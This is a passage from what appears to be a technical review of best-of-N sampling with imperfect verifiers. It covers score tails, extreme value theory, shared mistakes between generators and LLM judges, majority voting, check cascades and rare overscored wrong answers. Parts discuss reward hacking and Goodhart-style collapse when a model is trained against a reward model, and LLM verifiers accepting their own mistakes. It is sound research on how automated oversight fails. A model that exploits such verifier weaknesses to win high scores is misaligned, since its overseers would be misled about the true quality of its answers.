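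Λ(s) = 1.5 · exp(s²/4.5 − (s − 2)²/2)

The exponent is −0.278s² + 2s − 2. The linear term, which comes from the higher mean of correct answers, dominates at moderate scores, but the squared term, which comes from the difference in spread, eventually outweighs it as the score rises. Local precision peaks at 0.88 near a score of 3.6, drops to one half near 6.3, and then tends to zero.

Only about one sample in 87,000 scores above 6.3, which might suggest that the problem is remote. But local precision starts to fall at 3.6, a score that one sample in 32 exceeds, so accuracy peaks at about 25 samples:

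| N | 1 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 86% | 87% | 85% | 78% | 64% | 42% |

With 100,000 samples, best-of-N does worse than picking an answer at random. This can't happen in the model with equal errors, where even power-law tails only bring accuracy back to the base rate. The verifier in this example still does fairly well by the usual measure, scoring the correct answer higher in 87 percent of correct–wrong pairs.

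The decline starts much later when the spreads are nearly equal. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 1.1 instead of 1.5, local precision would peak near a score of 11.5, which fewer than one sample in 10²¹ exceeds. A slightly wider spread among wrong answers therefore guarantees a decline in theory, but only after more samples than anyone could draw.

Gui and colleagues proved the corresponding result for normal errors whose spread varies with quality. As N grows, the quality of the top-scored sample approaches the level at which errors are widest. In all six simulations testing this with the widest errors on the best answers, quality was highest at the largest N tested, 512. With the widest errors on the worst answers, quality clearly declined in four of six simulations, and the largest decline took it below that of a random choice.

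When answers are either right or wrong, an extreme score most likely comes from whichever of the two groups has the heavier tail in its scores. If the tails have the same shape, it most likely comes from the group with the wider spread. If the spreads also match, it most likely comes from the group with the higher average.

### Selection by a high threshold

An earlier paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), is mainly about training a model by reinforcement learning on an imperfect reward, but two of its theorems cover a simpler procedure that selects by threshold instead of by rank, accepting any answer whose score exceeds t. Each score is again true quality V plus an error X. Assuming that X and V are independent, the theorems describe the average quality of the accepted answers as t rises without limit.

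Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors and has three further assumptions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. If the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. The chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by t^p for some p above 1, must become negligible compared with the chance that X exceeds t.

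The average quality of accepted answers then tends to the ordinary average of V, so in the limit selection doesn't improve average quality. This is because an enormous score almost always comes from an enormous error on an ordinary answer. Under the third assumption, quality high enough to supply most of the score is far rarer than an enormous error. Under the second, quality and error are rarely both fairly large. The tail of X is so flat at enormous errors that a small difference in quality barely changes how likely the score is, so the quality of accepted answers looks like that of a random sample.

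Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. It requires that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, tends to zero as t grows. If V also has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers grows without limit. Normal errors meet the condition. Errors with exponential tails do not, because the ratio tends to a positive constant. They are not subexponential either, so neither theorem covers this case, where the 88 percent plateau appeared.

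When an answer is simply right or wrong, V has an upper limit. Theorem 5 still applies, and under its conditions precision falls back to the base accuracy. Theorem 6 doesn't apply as stated, but the ratio argument in its proof also works for two quality levels and shows that precision tends to 1. Both results carry over to best-of-N, which tends to the same limit as a strict threshold. If a moderate N beats a random choice but the limit does not, accuracy must decline at some point as N grows further.

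Independence between error and quality matters even when errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only answers of middling quality have any error, so those answers get all the extreme scores.

They also simulated best-of-N, with N from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each value. Quality followed either a normal distribution or a Student t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and had a standard deviation of 2. The error had a standard deviation of 1 when its distribution had one, and in those cases quality accounted for four fifths of the variance in the scores.

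| Error distribution | True quality of the winner as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises throughout |
| Log-normal, or Student t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom | Rises, then falls from N of about 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases; the sixth peaks near the end of the range |
| Lévy (so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite) | Never clearly better than a random sample |

The late peak occurred when quality had the heavier of the two tails tested for it and the error had five degrees of freedom. The peak positions are rough because an average over 100 trials is noisy, but the contrast between normal and heavy-tailed errors is clear. A score that correlates at 0.89 with true quality, as these did whenever the variance was finite, can become misleading after a few hundred samples.

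### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) work directly with the scores of correct and wrong answers instead of splitting scores into quality and error. Out of N samples, about pN are correct and (1 − p)N are wrong. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every wrong answer.

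Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes each group's highest score by a typical value and a random scatter around it, both of which may change with N. The result depends on the gap between the two typical values compared with the scatter. Yano and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- The gap grows without limit in favour of correct answers, and accuracy tends to 1.
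- It grows without limit in favour of wrong answers, and accuracy tends to 0.
- It settles at a finite value, and accuracy tends to a limit in between. They call this the critical regime.

The earlier examples fit this scheme. With normal errors of equal spread, the two typical maxima stay about 2 apart while the scatter slowly shrinks, so a correct answer eventually gets the top score. With exponential-type errors, the gap and the scatter both stay constant, so accuracy levels off at 88 percent. With power-law errors, the scatter grows in proportion to the cube root of N, and a gap of 2 becomes too small to matter. The number of answers in each group then decides the outcome, and accuracy returns to p. When wrong answers have the wider normal distribution, their typical maximum eventually exceeds that of the correct answers, and the difference keeps growing.

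Yano and colleagues expect the critical regime to be very rare in practice, because two normal distributions produce it only if they are identical. That conclusion depends on the scores being normal. The plateau and the return to base accuracy both belong to the critical regime, even though correct answers score 2 units higher on average in both examples.

The three regimes describe only the limit. The step from one sample to two, as shown earlier, raises accuracy if correct answers win most pairs, whatever the tails. Combining the first step with the limit gives four typical patterns:

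| | Correct answers win at the extremes | Wrong answers win at the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers win most pairs | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Wrong answers win most pairs | Accuracy falls, then recovers | Accuracy falls |

When scores are normally distributed, the accuracy of the top-scored sample rises and then falls only if correct answers have the higher mean score and wrong answers have the larger spread. Yano and colleagues simulated all four combinations of mean and spread, with base accuracies of 5, 10, 30 and 50 percent, and the curves had the predicted shapes. Because the simulated scores were drawn from normal distributions, this match confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether real scores behave the same way. Yano and colleagues also used the theory to build a rule for when to stop sampling.

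The theory implies that even when selection with an imperfect verifier improves with N, it improves much more slowly than coverage, which approaches 1 exponentially fast. If correct answers' scores are normal with a spread r times that of wrong answers, where r is above 1, the chance of picking a wrong answer shrinks roughly as N^(−(r² − 1)). With r = 1.5, that is N^(−1.25). With equal spreads, the exponent is zero, and Gui and colleagues found that the failure rate shrinks more slowly than any power of N. A growing gap between coverage and accuracy is therefore normal even when accuracy never falls as N grows.

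### Why a heavy tail alone settles nothing

Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't affect A(N), but it can turn a light tail into a heavy one or the reverse.

Replacing every score s by e^s in the example with normal errors of equal spread makes the scores of correct and wrong answers log-normal, which is a heavy-tailed distribution. The system still submits the same answers. Its accuracy still tends to 1 because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, leaving their ratio unchanged.

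The theorems about heavy-tailed errors apply on a scale where score equals quality plus an independent error. They no longer apply after the transformation, because the errors then multiply the scores instead of adding to them. On every scale, the outcome depends on how the upper tail of wrong answers' scores compares with that of correct answers' scores.

Limiting scores to a fixed range does not prevent accuracy from falling as more samples are drawn. Many verifiers report a probability of correctness between 0 and 1, and a bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed in the usual sense. Suppose that the power-law scores pass through the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps every number into that range. A score of 10 becomes 0.99995 and a score of 20 becomes 0.999999998. The order is the same, so accuracy still peaks at about ten samples and falls back towards 50 percent. The top scores are now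 very close to 1, and the outcome depends on whether correct or wrong answers are denser there.

Rounding and clipping are different because they create ties. If the system rounds these squeezed scores to four decimal places, every original score above about 9.9 becomes 1. A random choice among the tied answers is correct about 66 percent of the time, so accuracy levels off there instead of falling to 50 percent. In the example with unequal spreads, treating all scores above 3.6 as equal would keep accuracy at about 87 percent for large N. Both changes help here by discarding the order of the top answers, which was misleading, but with a good verifier they would discard useful information.

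The size of the scores does matter in reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to raise its average score. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised the magnitude of a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping each score's sign. This gives the scores much heavier tails but preserves the order of the answers, so best-of-N would still pick the same ones. They then trained a model on the transformed scores, with a standard penalty for drifting from the original model. As training went on, its ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

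The same paper bounds how much best-of-N raises the average reward-model score, assuming that the scores are sub-Weibull with parameter θ. This means that the chance of a score beyond t in either direction is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K. Setting θ = 2 covers normal-type tails, θ = 1 covers exponential ones, and θ < 1 allows heavier tails, though not power laws. For large N, the difference between the winner's average score and that of a single sample grows at most in proportion to (log N)^(1/θ).

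Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids severe "catastrophic Goodhart behavior" under such rewards. The bound supports this only in that it limits how fast the score can grow with N, but not how much accuracy or true quality can be lost. If the errors in the opening example have density proportional to exp(−√|e|), then θ is one half and the bound holds, with scores growing at most like (log N)². But for large s the density ratio is exp(√s − √(s − 2)), which tends to 1, so accuracy still falls back to 50 percent.

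### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts that Llama 2 7B-chat wrote, each starting from five random tokens. The scores were roughly normally distributed with a longer tail on the low side, and the standard checks gave no evidence of a heavy upper tail. Starling's scores for strings of random tokens were less clear, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but such strings are unlike anything a generator would submit.

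They took light-tailed scores as a strong sign that the errors are light-tailed too. Zhang and colleagues also report that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained for. Neither finding rules out a decline in accuracy. In the example with unequal spreads, the combined scores also have a light tail, yet accuracy eventually drops below that of a random answer. The Starling sample didn't label answers as right or wrong, so it can't show whether their scores had different spreads.

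Yano and colleagues supply the missing comparison. They took a public collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator, drawn from maths and programming benchmarks, and scored the answers with six reward models. They report summary statistics for three combinations of generator and benchmark, which makes 18 comparisons of correct and wrong answers. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Four of the comparisons, all with Skywork reward models, show the range:

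| Generator and benchmark | Reward model | Mean score, correct and wrong | Variance, correct and wrong | Skewness, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B on GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 6.4 and 2.5 | 2.2 and 7.5 | −0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B on MATH | Qwen3-8B | 8.3 and 4.7 | 7.1 and 12 | −0.89 |
| Pythia-12B on MATH | Qwen3-8B | −0.78 and −5.2 | 19 and 20 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B on MATH | Qwen3-4B | 17 and 11 | 35 and 22 | 0.39 |

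They found that in 71 percent of individual problems, correct answers had a higher mean score and wrong answers had a larger spread of scores. They suggest that this may be evidence of frequent reward hacking, their term for accuracy that rises and then falls.

The numbers don't fully support that reading, because variance depends on both tails of the score distribution, while best-of-N depends only on the upper one. The wrong answers' scores are negatively skewed in the first two rows, as they were in 12 of the 18 comparisons, which means they extend further downward than upward. Much of their extra variance may therefore come from very low scores, which best-of-N never selects. Some of the differences in variance are also small, as in the third row, and may not matter until N is extremely large.

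Their tests of distribution shape also point to skewness. For Pythia's answers to MATH problems, scored by the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, a normal distribution passed the test for 45 percent of the sets of correct answers and 23 percent of the sets of wrong ones. A skewed normal distribution passed for 65 and 43 percent. The Student t distribution, which allows heavy tails on both sides, did about as well as the normal, at 44 and 27 percent. But these tests depend mostly on the bulk of the scores, so a good fit is weak evidence about the top one in a thousand.

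The accuracy curves are a more direct check. Yano and colleagues give totals for four of the reward models, and with each one, average accuracy over the whole collection rose at every step from 32 samples to 8,192. With the Skywork Qwen3-8B model, it rose from 33.5 to 39.5 percent. With the same model, accuracy fell from 16 to 5 percent on the cases they classed as reward hacking, but they defined those cases by a fall in accuracy. Some problems therefore show the decline that the theory allows, but too few to lower the average within this range.

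Gui and colleagues tested whether the tail of the scores alone can be used to predict a decline. The spread of the top scores was no better than guessing at predicting where a limit on N would help (AUROC 0.355). The measure that worked well in the same tests requires answers already known to be right or wrong.

Gui and colleagues proved that if a verifier's errors are normally distributed except for a tiny share from a power-law distribution, the top-scored answers still eventually become no better than random ones. Making that share smaller only delays the decline, perhaps until more samples have been drawn than any labelled pool contains, so a labelled sample may not reveal it.

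## When the verifier shares the generator's mistakes

If scores are quality plus random error, each wrong sample has a separate chance of scoring high by luck. In practice, a verifier may overrate the same wrong answer every time it appears. If the verifier works through the pencil question itself, it may also get 37 and give a high score to every sample that ends in 37. The generator makes this mistake often, so a large pool almost certainly contains it.

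The damage from a mistake depends on both how often the generator makes it and how highly the verifier scores it. A mistake that occurs in one sample out of ten has a 65 percent chance of appearing in a pool of ten, compared with 1 percent for a mistake that occurs in one sample out of a thousand. A common mistake that the verifier scores highly therefore does harm after only a few samples, but even a common mistake does no harm if the verifier scores it low.

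### A worked example

Suppose 60 percent of the questions in a test set are clear questions and 40 percent are trap questions. On a clear question, each sample has a 0.2 probability of being correct, and the verifier always scores correct answers above wrong ones. On a trap question, each sample has a 0.5 probability of being correct and a 0.1 probability of containing a misconception that the verifier scores above everything else. Correct answers rank next, and the remaining wrong answers rank last.

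On a clear question, accuracy equals coverage, 1 − 0.8^N. On a trap question, best-of-N succeeds if no sample contains the misconception and at least one is correct. The chance that no sample contains the misconception is 0.9^N, and from this we subtract 0.4^N, the chance that every sample is an ordinary wrong answer. Overall accuracy is then:

A(N) = 0.6·(1 − 0.8^N) + 0.4·(0.9^N − 0.4^N)

| N | Clear questions | Trap questions | Overall accuracy | Coverage |
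|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 32.0% | 32% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% | 55.9% | 64% |
| 10 | 89% | 35% | 67.5% | 94% |
| 20 | 99% | 12% | 64.2% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 60.0% | 100% |

Overall accuracy peaks at 10 samples and then falls towards 60 percent. Accuracy on the clear questions rises throughout, while accuracy on the trap questions peaks at three samples and then drops to zero. Between 10 and 20 samples, gains on the clear questions add 5.8 points to overall accuracy, and losses on the trap questions subtract 9.1 points.

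The usual statistics would not identify the trap questions. The generator's single-sample accuracy is higher on them than on the clear questions. The verifier scores the correct answer above the wrong one in 80 percent of correct–wrong pairs on the trap questions, and in 92 percent on average over the whole set. A plain majority vote over many samples would get the trap questions right, because correct answers outnumber the misconception five to one.

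The decline also depends on the misconception outscoring correct answers. Suppose the verifier can only accept or reject, and it accepts both the correct answers and the misconception. A random choice among the accepted answers to a trap question is then correct with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent. Overall accuracy rises to 93 percent and stays there, whereas it eventually falls to 60 percent if the verifier scores the misconception higher than correct answers.

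### Verifiers accept mistakes like their own

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models judged other models' answers on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The overstatement tended to be larger for models from the judge's own provider or family.

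However, a judge might be lenient towards every model, or one model's mistakes might be unusually convincing. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects using six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each model answered questions from five medical-image datasets. All six then judged each of the 20,394 wrong answers, with no indication of which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 judgments.

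The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed for each verifier's general leniency and for how readily verifiers in general accepted each generator's mistakes. For all six models, the odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were higher when the verifier had written the wrong answer itself, ranging from 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a verifier that accepts 60 percent of other models' mistakes would accept between 78 and 93 percent of its own.

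Part of this effect may be a model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong. That preference does little harm in best-of-N with a single generator, because it raises the scores of all the candidates together. Jin and colleagues tested whether the preference was stronger for wrong answers, using 1,200 further answers, half of them correct. It was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.2 to 12.0. The difference was 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B but about −1 for MedGemma, the model with the factor of 8.53. The large odds ratios therefore probably overstate the part of the effect that matters for selection.

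Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem. When the original answer was wrong and the model solved the question again without seeing it, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old mistake 79 percent of the time. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8 percent of the new answers were correct. The verifiers mostly made the same mistake independently, so seeing the proposed answer can't be the main cause.

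*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in text, using 37 models and nine benchmarks of maths, logic and knowledge. It measured a verifier's benefit as its precision minus the generator's base accuracy. The benefit was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

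For 12 of the models, Lu and colleagues used numerical representations of the text to measure how similar each generator's solutions were to each verifier's. In both the 24 pairs within families and the 108 across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Across families, the benefit of verification also fell significantly as similarity increased.

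Shared mistakes may not fully explain this correlation. Two strong models write similar solutions partly because both are often right, and the mistakes of strong models are harder to catch anyway. Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking may also add so little because some models already check their work within their solutions. Qwen3 models did so in 96 percent of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73 percent, compared with 1 to 2 percent for older Llama and Qwen models.

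The benefit was also larger for maths and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid can be checked against the rules without solving the puzzle, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. If the verifier and the generator lack the same knowledge, the verifier has no separate way to find the error.

### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

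*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) paired 15 models as generators and verifiers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Every generator had produced at least one wrong solution to each problem used, so the difference isn't simply that strong models fail only on hard problems. The two Qwen models may share mistakes, but nearly all the verifiers missed more errors when the generator was stronger.

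Weak models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model's early mistake tended to lead to a coherent solution with a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that verifiers often write their own solution and compare it with the proposed one. On the hardest problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39 percent of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. A verifier that works this way would also accept a wrong answer whenever its own solution contained the matching mistake.

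Switching to a verifier from another model family can help with mistakes that only related models miss, but not with mistakes that are hard for every model to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), human experts labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to olympiad-level maths problems. When used as verifiers, Gemini and GPT-5 each caught a smaller share of the mistakes in Gemini's solutions than in either other model's. At least some of Gemini's mistakes were therefore hard to catch in general, so its low catch rate on its own solutions need not reflect a blind spot for its own work.

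Even a test suite, which shares no training data with the generator, passes a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, using the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set as the ground truth. The original tests passed 1.5 percent of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31 percent of GPT-4o's. The models ranked almost the same by accuracy as by false positive rate, which confirmed an earlier finding by Stroebl and colleagues.

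A higher false positive rate doesn't necessarily make the submitted answers worse, because a stronger generator writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose correct programs always pass, and the weaker model is right 10 percent of the time and the stronger one 90 percent. With the false positive rates above, 88 percent of the weaker model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97 percent of the stronger model's.

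With reward models, the effect depended on the acceptance threshold. Iyengar compared two Llama-3.1 models on MATH-500 using 19 reward models and a fixed threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers passed more often than the 8-billion-parameter model's with 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only nine of the 19, about what would be expected by chance.

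The reward models evidently gave higher scores to all of the stronger model's answers, right and wrong. A uniform rise doesn't change which answer best-of-N selects. But the adjusted comparison covers only one point on each ROC curve, so it can't show whether the stronger model's mistakes are overrepresented among the very highest scores.

### Accepting a mistake and ranking it first

High acceptance of wrong answers is not yet evidence of a decline, which only a test of selection at several values of N can reveal. The studies differ in how close they come:

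| Study | What it measured | Answers per question in the selection test |
|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Accuracy according to judges, compared with true accuracy | No selection test |
| Jin and colleagues | Acceptance of individual answers, and five rounds of self-correction | No selection test |
| Pandit and colleagues | Acceptance of individual steps and solutions | No selection test |
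| Zhou and colleagues | Acceptance, and the accuracy of a random accepted answer | 64 |
| Lu and colleagues | Acceptance, and accuracy when sampling until one answer is accepted | Up to 10 |
| Iyengar, with language-model judges | Acceptance, and the accuracy of a random accepted answer | 4, 16 and 64 |

The last three studies did select answers, but they used yes-or-no verdicts, which normally lead to a plateau. A decline like the one in the worked example requires graded scores that rank the mistake above the correct answer, so these studies were unlikely to show one.

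Accuracy fell as N grew in the graded-score experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, Gui and colleagues, and, on some problems, Yano and colleagues, but none of those results identifies shared mistakes as the cause. The evidence so far supports each part of the explanation separately. A direct test would find the most common wrong answer to each question, pick out the questions on which the verifier scores it above the correct answer, and see whether accuracy falls on those questions as N grows.

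Jin and colleagues tested a different procedure, in which a model revised its answer five times using its own verdicts as feedback, and found that average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. This shows that false approval can keep a mistake in place, but the procedure revises one answer instead of choosing among many.

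### Why asking again may not help

Running a verifier several times, or using several verifiers, reduces random errors. *SETS* (2025) found that averaging repeated self-checks helped separate right answers from wrong ones, though the improvement usually levelled off quickly. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), requiring a larger majority of repeated checks also made a small model's verdicts more accurate. Repetition can't remove a mistake that the verifier makes nearly every time, and it can make the wrong answer even more likely to be accepted.

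Iyengar works out when this lowers precision. Suppose that each answer has its own probability q of acceptance on a single call, and that the system accepts an answer if most of k calls accept it. As k grows, answers with q above one half are almost always accepted and answers with q below one half are almost always rejected. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true and false positive rates with one call, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the rates with a majority of k calls. Then k calls lower the precision that best-of-N approaches for large N exactly when

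Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

For voting to lower precision, it must increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40 percent of answers are correct. Ninety percent of the correct answers always pass and the rest never do, so voting doesn't change their acceptance. Sixty percent of the wrong answers pass 75 percent of verifier calls, and the rest pass 5 percent. Precision is 56 percent with one call, 54 percent with three, 51 percent with nine and 50 percent in the limit.

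Accepting more wrong answers doesn't by itself lower precision. If every correct answer instead passes 60 percent of judge calls, voting raises the acceptance rate for correct answers from 60 percent toward 100 percent as more calls are added. Precision then rises from 46 percent toward 53 percent, even though the judges also accept more wrong answers.

Iyengar tested the condition on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with each call going to a random one of eight language-model judges. Going from one call to a majority of nine had these effects:

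| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
| Precision limit on individual questions | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Average precision limit | stayed at 72% | rose from 57% to 64% |
| Accuracy with 4, 16 and 64 samples | changed by −0.3 to +0.1 points | rose by 1.2, 3.3 and 4.8 points |

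At least six of the eight judges agreed in accepting a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500. A single call accepted a wrong answer about half the time, so independent judges would have reached this level of agreement on only about 15 percent of them. Most questions met the condition for harm, but the losses were small and were offset by gains on other questions. Voting on MATH-500 therefore wasted compute but hardly reduced accuracy. On GPQA, where the judges were less likely to agree in accepting wrong answers, voting helped.

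By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. The correlation was stronger among highly accurate judges, including those from different companies.

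By this formula, a panel can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, or about 2.6 and 4.8 in these two cases, however many similar judges one adds. Some of the overlap may not be real error, because several judges can reasonably disagree with a doubtful label. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, but could not rule out that disagreement among human raters and unstated marking conventions had contributed.

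Letting a verifier reason for longer can help even when taking a majority vote over more judgments does not. Pandit and colleagues had the open model gpt-oss-20B judge whether each step of a proof was correct, and found that a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments was not meaningfully better than a single one. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71 on a measure that combines how well it recognizes correct steps and how well it detects wrong ones.

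A system can also require every check to accept an answer. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses this rule and finds that shared mistakes limit it as well. Suppose that half of the answers are correct and that each check accepts a correct answer with probability 0.9. One wrong answer in ten contains a misconception that always passes, and the others pass each check with probability 0.2. The precision of the answers that pass every check is then:

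| Number of checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 76% | 86% | 87% | 85% | 78% | 55% |

The first few checks remove the ordinary mistakes. After three checks, more than 90 percent of the remaining wrong answers contain the misconception. Further checks never remove these answers, but each one rejects a tenth of the remaining correct answers, so precision falls. If the checks never rejected a correct answer, precision would level off at 91 percent.

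Han proved that a similar decline can occur even if no mistake passes every time. The long-run result depends on whether answers that pass almost every check are rarer among the correct answers or the wrong ones. If they are rarer among the correct ones, precision eventually falls, even when a single check accepts correct answers far more often than wrong ones.

Assuming that checks are independent can also make a system look much safer than it is. In one of Han's calculations, half of the answers are correct and always pass, a check accepts 30 percent of wrong answers on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Of the answers that pass ten checks, 1.8 percent are wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected if the checks were independent. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so the size of the effect in deployed systems is still an open question.

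Han recommends making the checks less alike, for example by using a different model family or an outside source of evidence, instead of adding more checks. Jin and colleagues found that changing the question can help even when the model stays the same. Their method solves the problem again from scratch, turns any disagreement with the proposed answer into a narrow question about the image, and has the model answer that question without seeing either solution. On average, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 73 to 40 percent. The share of correct answers accepted also fell, from about 84 to 62 percent, so much of the improvement came from stricter checking. In their tests, 41 percent of answers were correct, so these averages imply that precision rose from roughly 45 to 52 percent.

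## Rare wrong answers that outscore everything else

The misconception in the trap questions appeared in one sample out of ten, so a pool of twenty usually contained it. A wrong answer that appears only once in a thousand or once in a million samples can also cause failures if the verifier scores it above every correct answer. Best-of-N submits that answer whenever the pool contains it, and a large enough pool nearly always will.

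### A model with two rates

Suppose that each sample is correct with probability p. With a much smaller probability q, it is an overscored answer, meaning a wrong answer that outscores every correct one. All other samples are ordinary wrong answers, which rank last. As with the trap questions, where p was 0.5 and q was 0.1, accuracy is the chance of drawing no overscored answer minus the chance of drawing only ordinary wrong ones:

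A(N) = (1 − q)^N − (1 − p − q)^N

One more sample can change the result in two ways. It turns a failure into a success if all N earlier samples were ordinary wrong answers and the new one is correct. It turns a success into a failure if the system was about to submit a correct answer and the new sample is overscored. The net effect is:

A(N+1) − A(N) = p(1 − p − q)^N − q·A(N)

The first term shrinks quickly, because a pool of nothing but ordinary wrong answers soon becomes very unlikely. The second term stays close to q for as long as accuracy is high. The two are equal at

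N = ln((p + q)/q) / ln((1 − q)/(1 − p − q))

which is roughly (1/p)·ln(p/q) when p is small and q is far below p. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the exact formula gives 43.8 and the approximation gives 46. Accuracy peaks at 0.948 with 44 samples. It then drops to 0.37 with 1,000 samples, and beyond about 2,300 samples best-of-N does worse than a single random answer. Yet this verifier scores the correct answer higher in 99.9 percent of correct–wrong pairs.

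The next table keeps p at 0.1 and makes overscored answers rarer:

| Overscored answers (q) | Best N | Accuracy at best N | Accuracy at N = 1,000 | N at which accuracy drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23 | 73% | 0% | about 70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44 | 95% | 37% | about 690 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 66 | 99% | 90% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 110 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | about 690,000 |

Making overscored answers ten times rarer moves the peak in accuracy only about 22 samples later, but it makes the fall after the peak ten times slower. If one answer in a million is overscored, accuracy starts to fall after 110 samples, but only slowly. It is still 99 percent at 10,000 samples and 90 percent at 100,000. The position of the peak is therefore a poor measure of how much harm extra samples do.

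The height of the peak depends almost entirely on the ratio of q to p. A question with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 peaks at 73 percent with 23 samples. A harder question with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001 peaks at 72 percent, but with 239 samples. An overscored answer rare enough to hardly matter on an easy question can therefore keep the peak low on a hard one.

### Why small tests miss them

If one answer in 1,000 is overscored, a pool of 100 labelled answers has a 90 percent chance of containing none. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one requires about 3/q labelled answers, which is 3,000 here and three million when q is one in a million. Accuracy at small N doesn't reveal the problem either. With p = 0.1, q = 0.001 and 32 samples, accuracy is 94 percent, only 3 points below coverage, and still rising with N.

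Reusing a labelled pool to estimate accuracy at larger N, as Hosseini and colleagues' formula does, has the same problem. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers to one question and uses them to estimate A(1,000). The pool has a 37 percent chance of containing no overscored answer, in which case the estimate is almost certainly 100 percent. Otherwise the estimate is zero. Across many pools the estimates average the true 37 percent, but no single pool gives an estimate close to it.

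Pooling many questions helps if the overscored answers are spread evenly among them. If they occur on only a few questions, their effect is hard to see in the average. Suppose that p is 0.1 on every question, but only one question in ten has overscored answers, again at a rate of one in 1,000. Average accuracy then peaks at 99 percent with 67 samples and falls only to 94 percent with 1,000, although accuracy on the affected questions has dropped to 37 percent.

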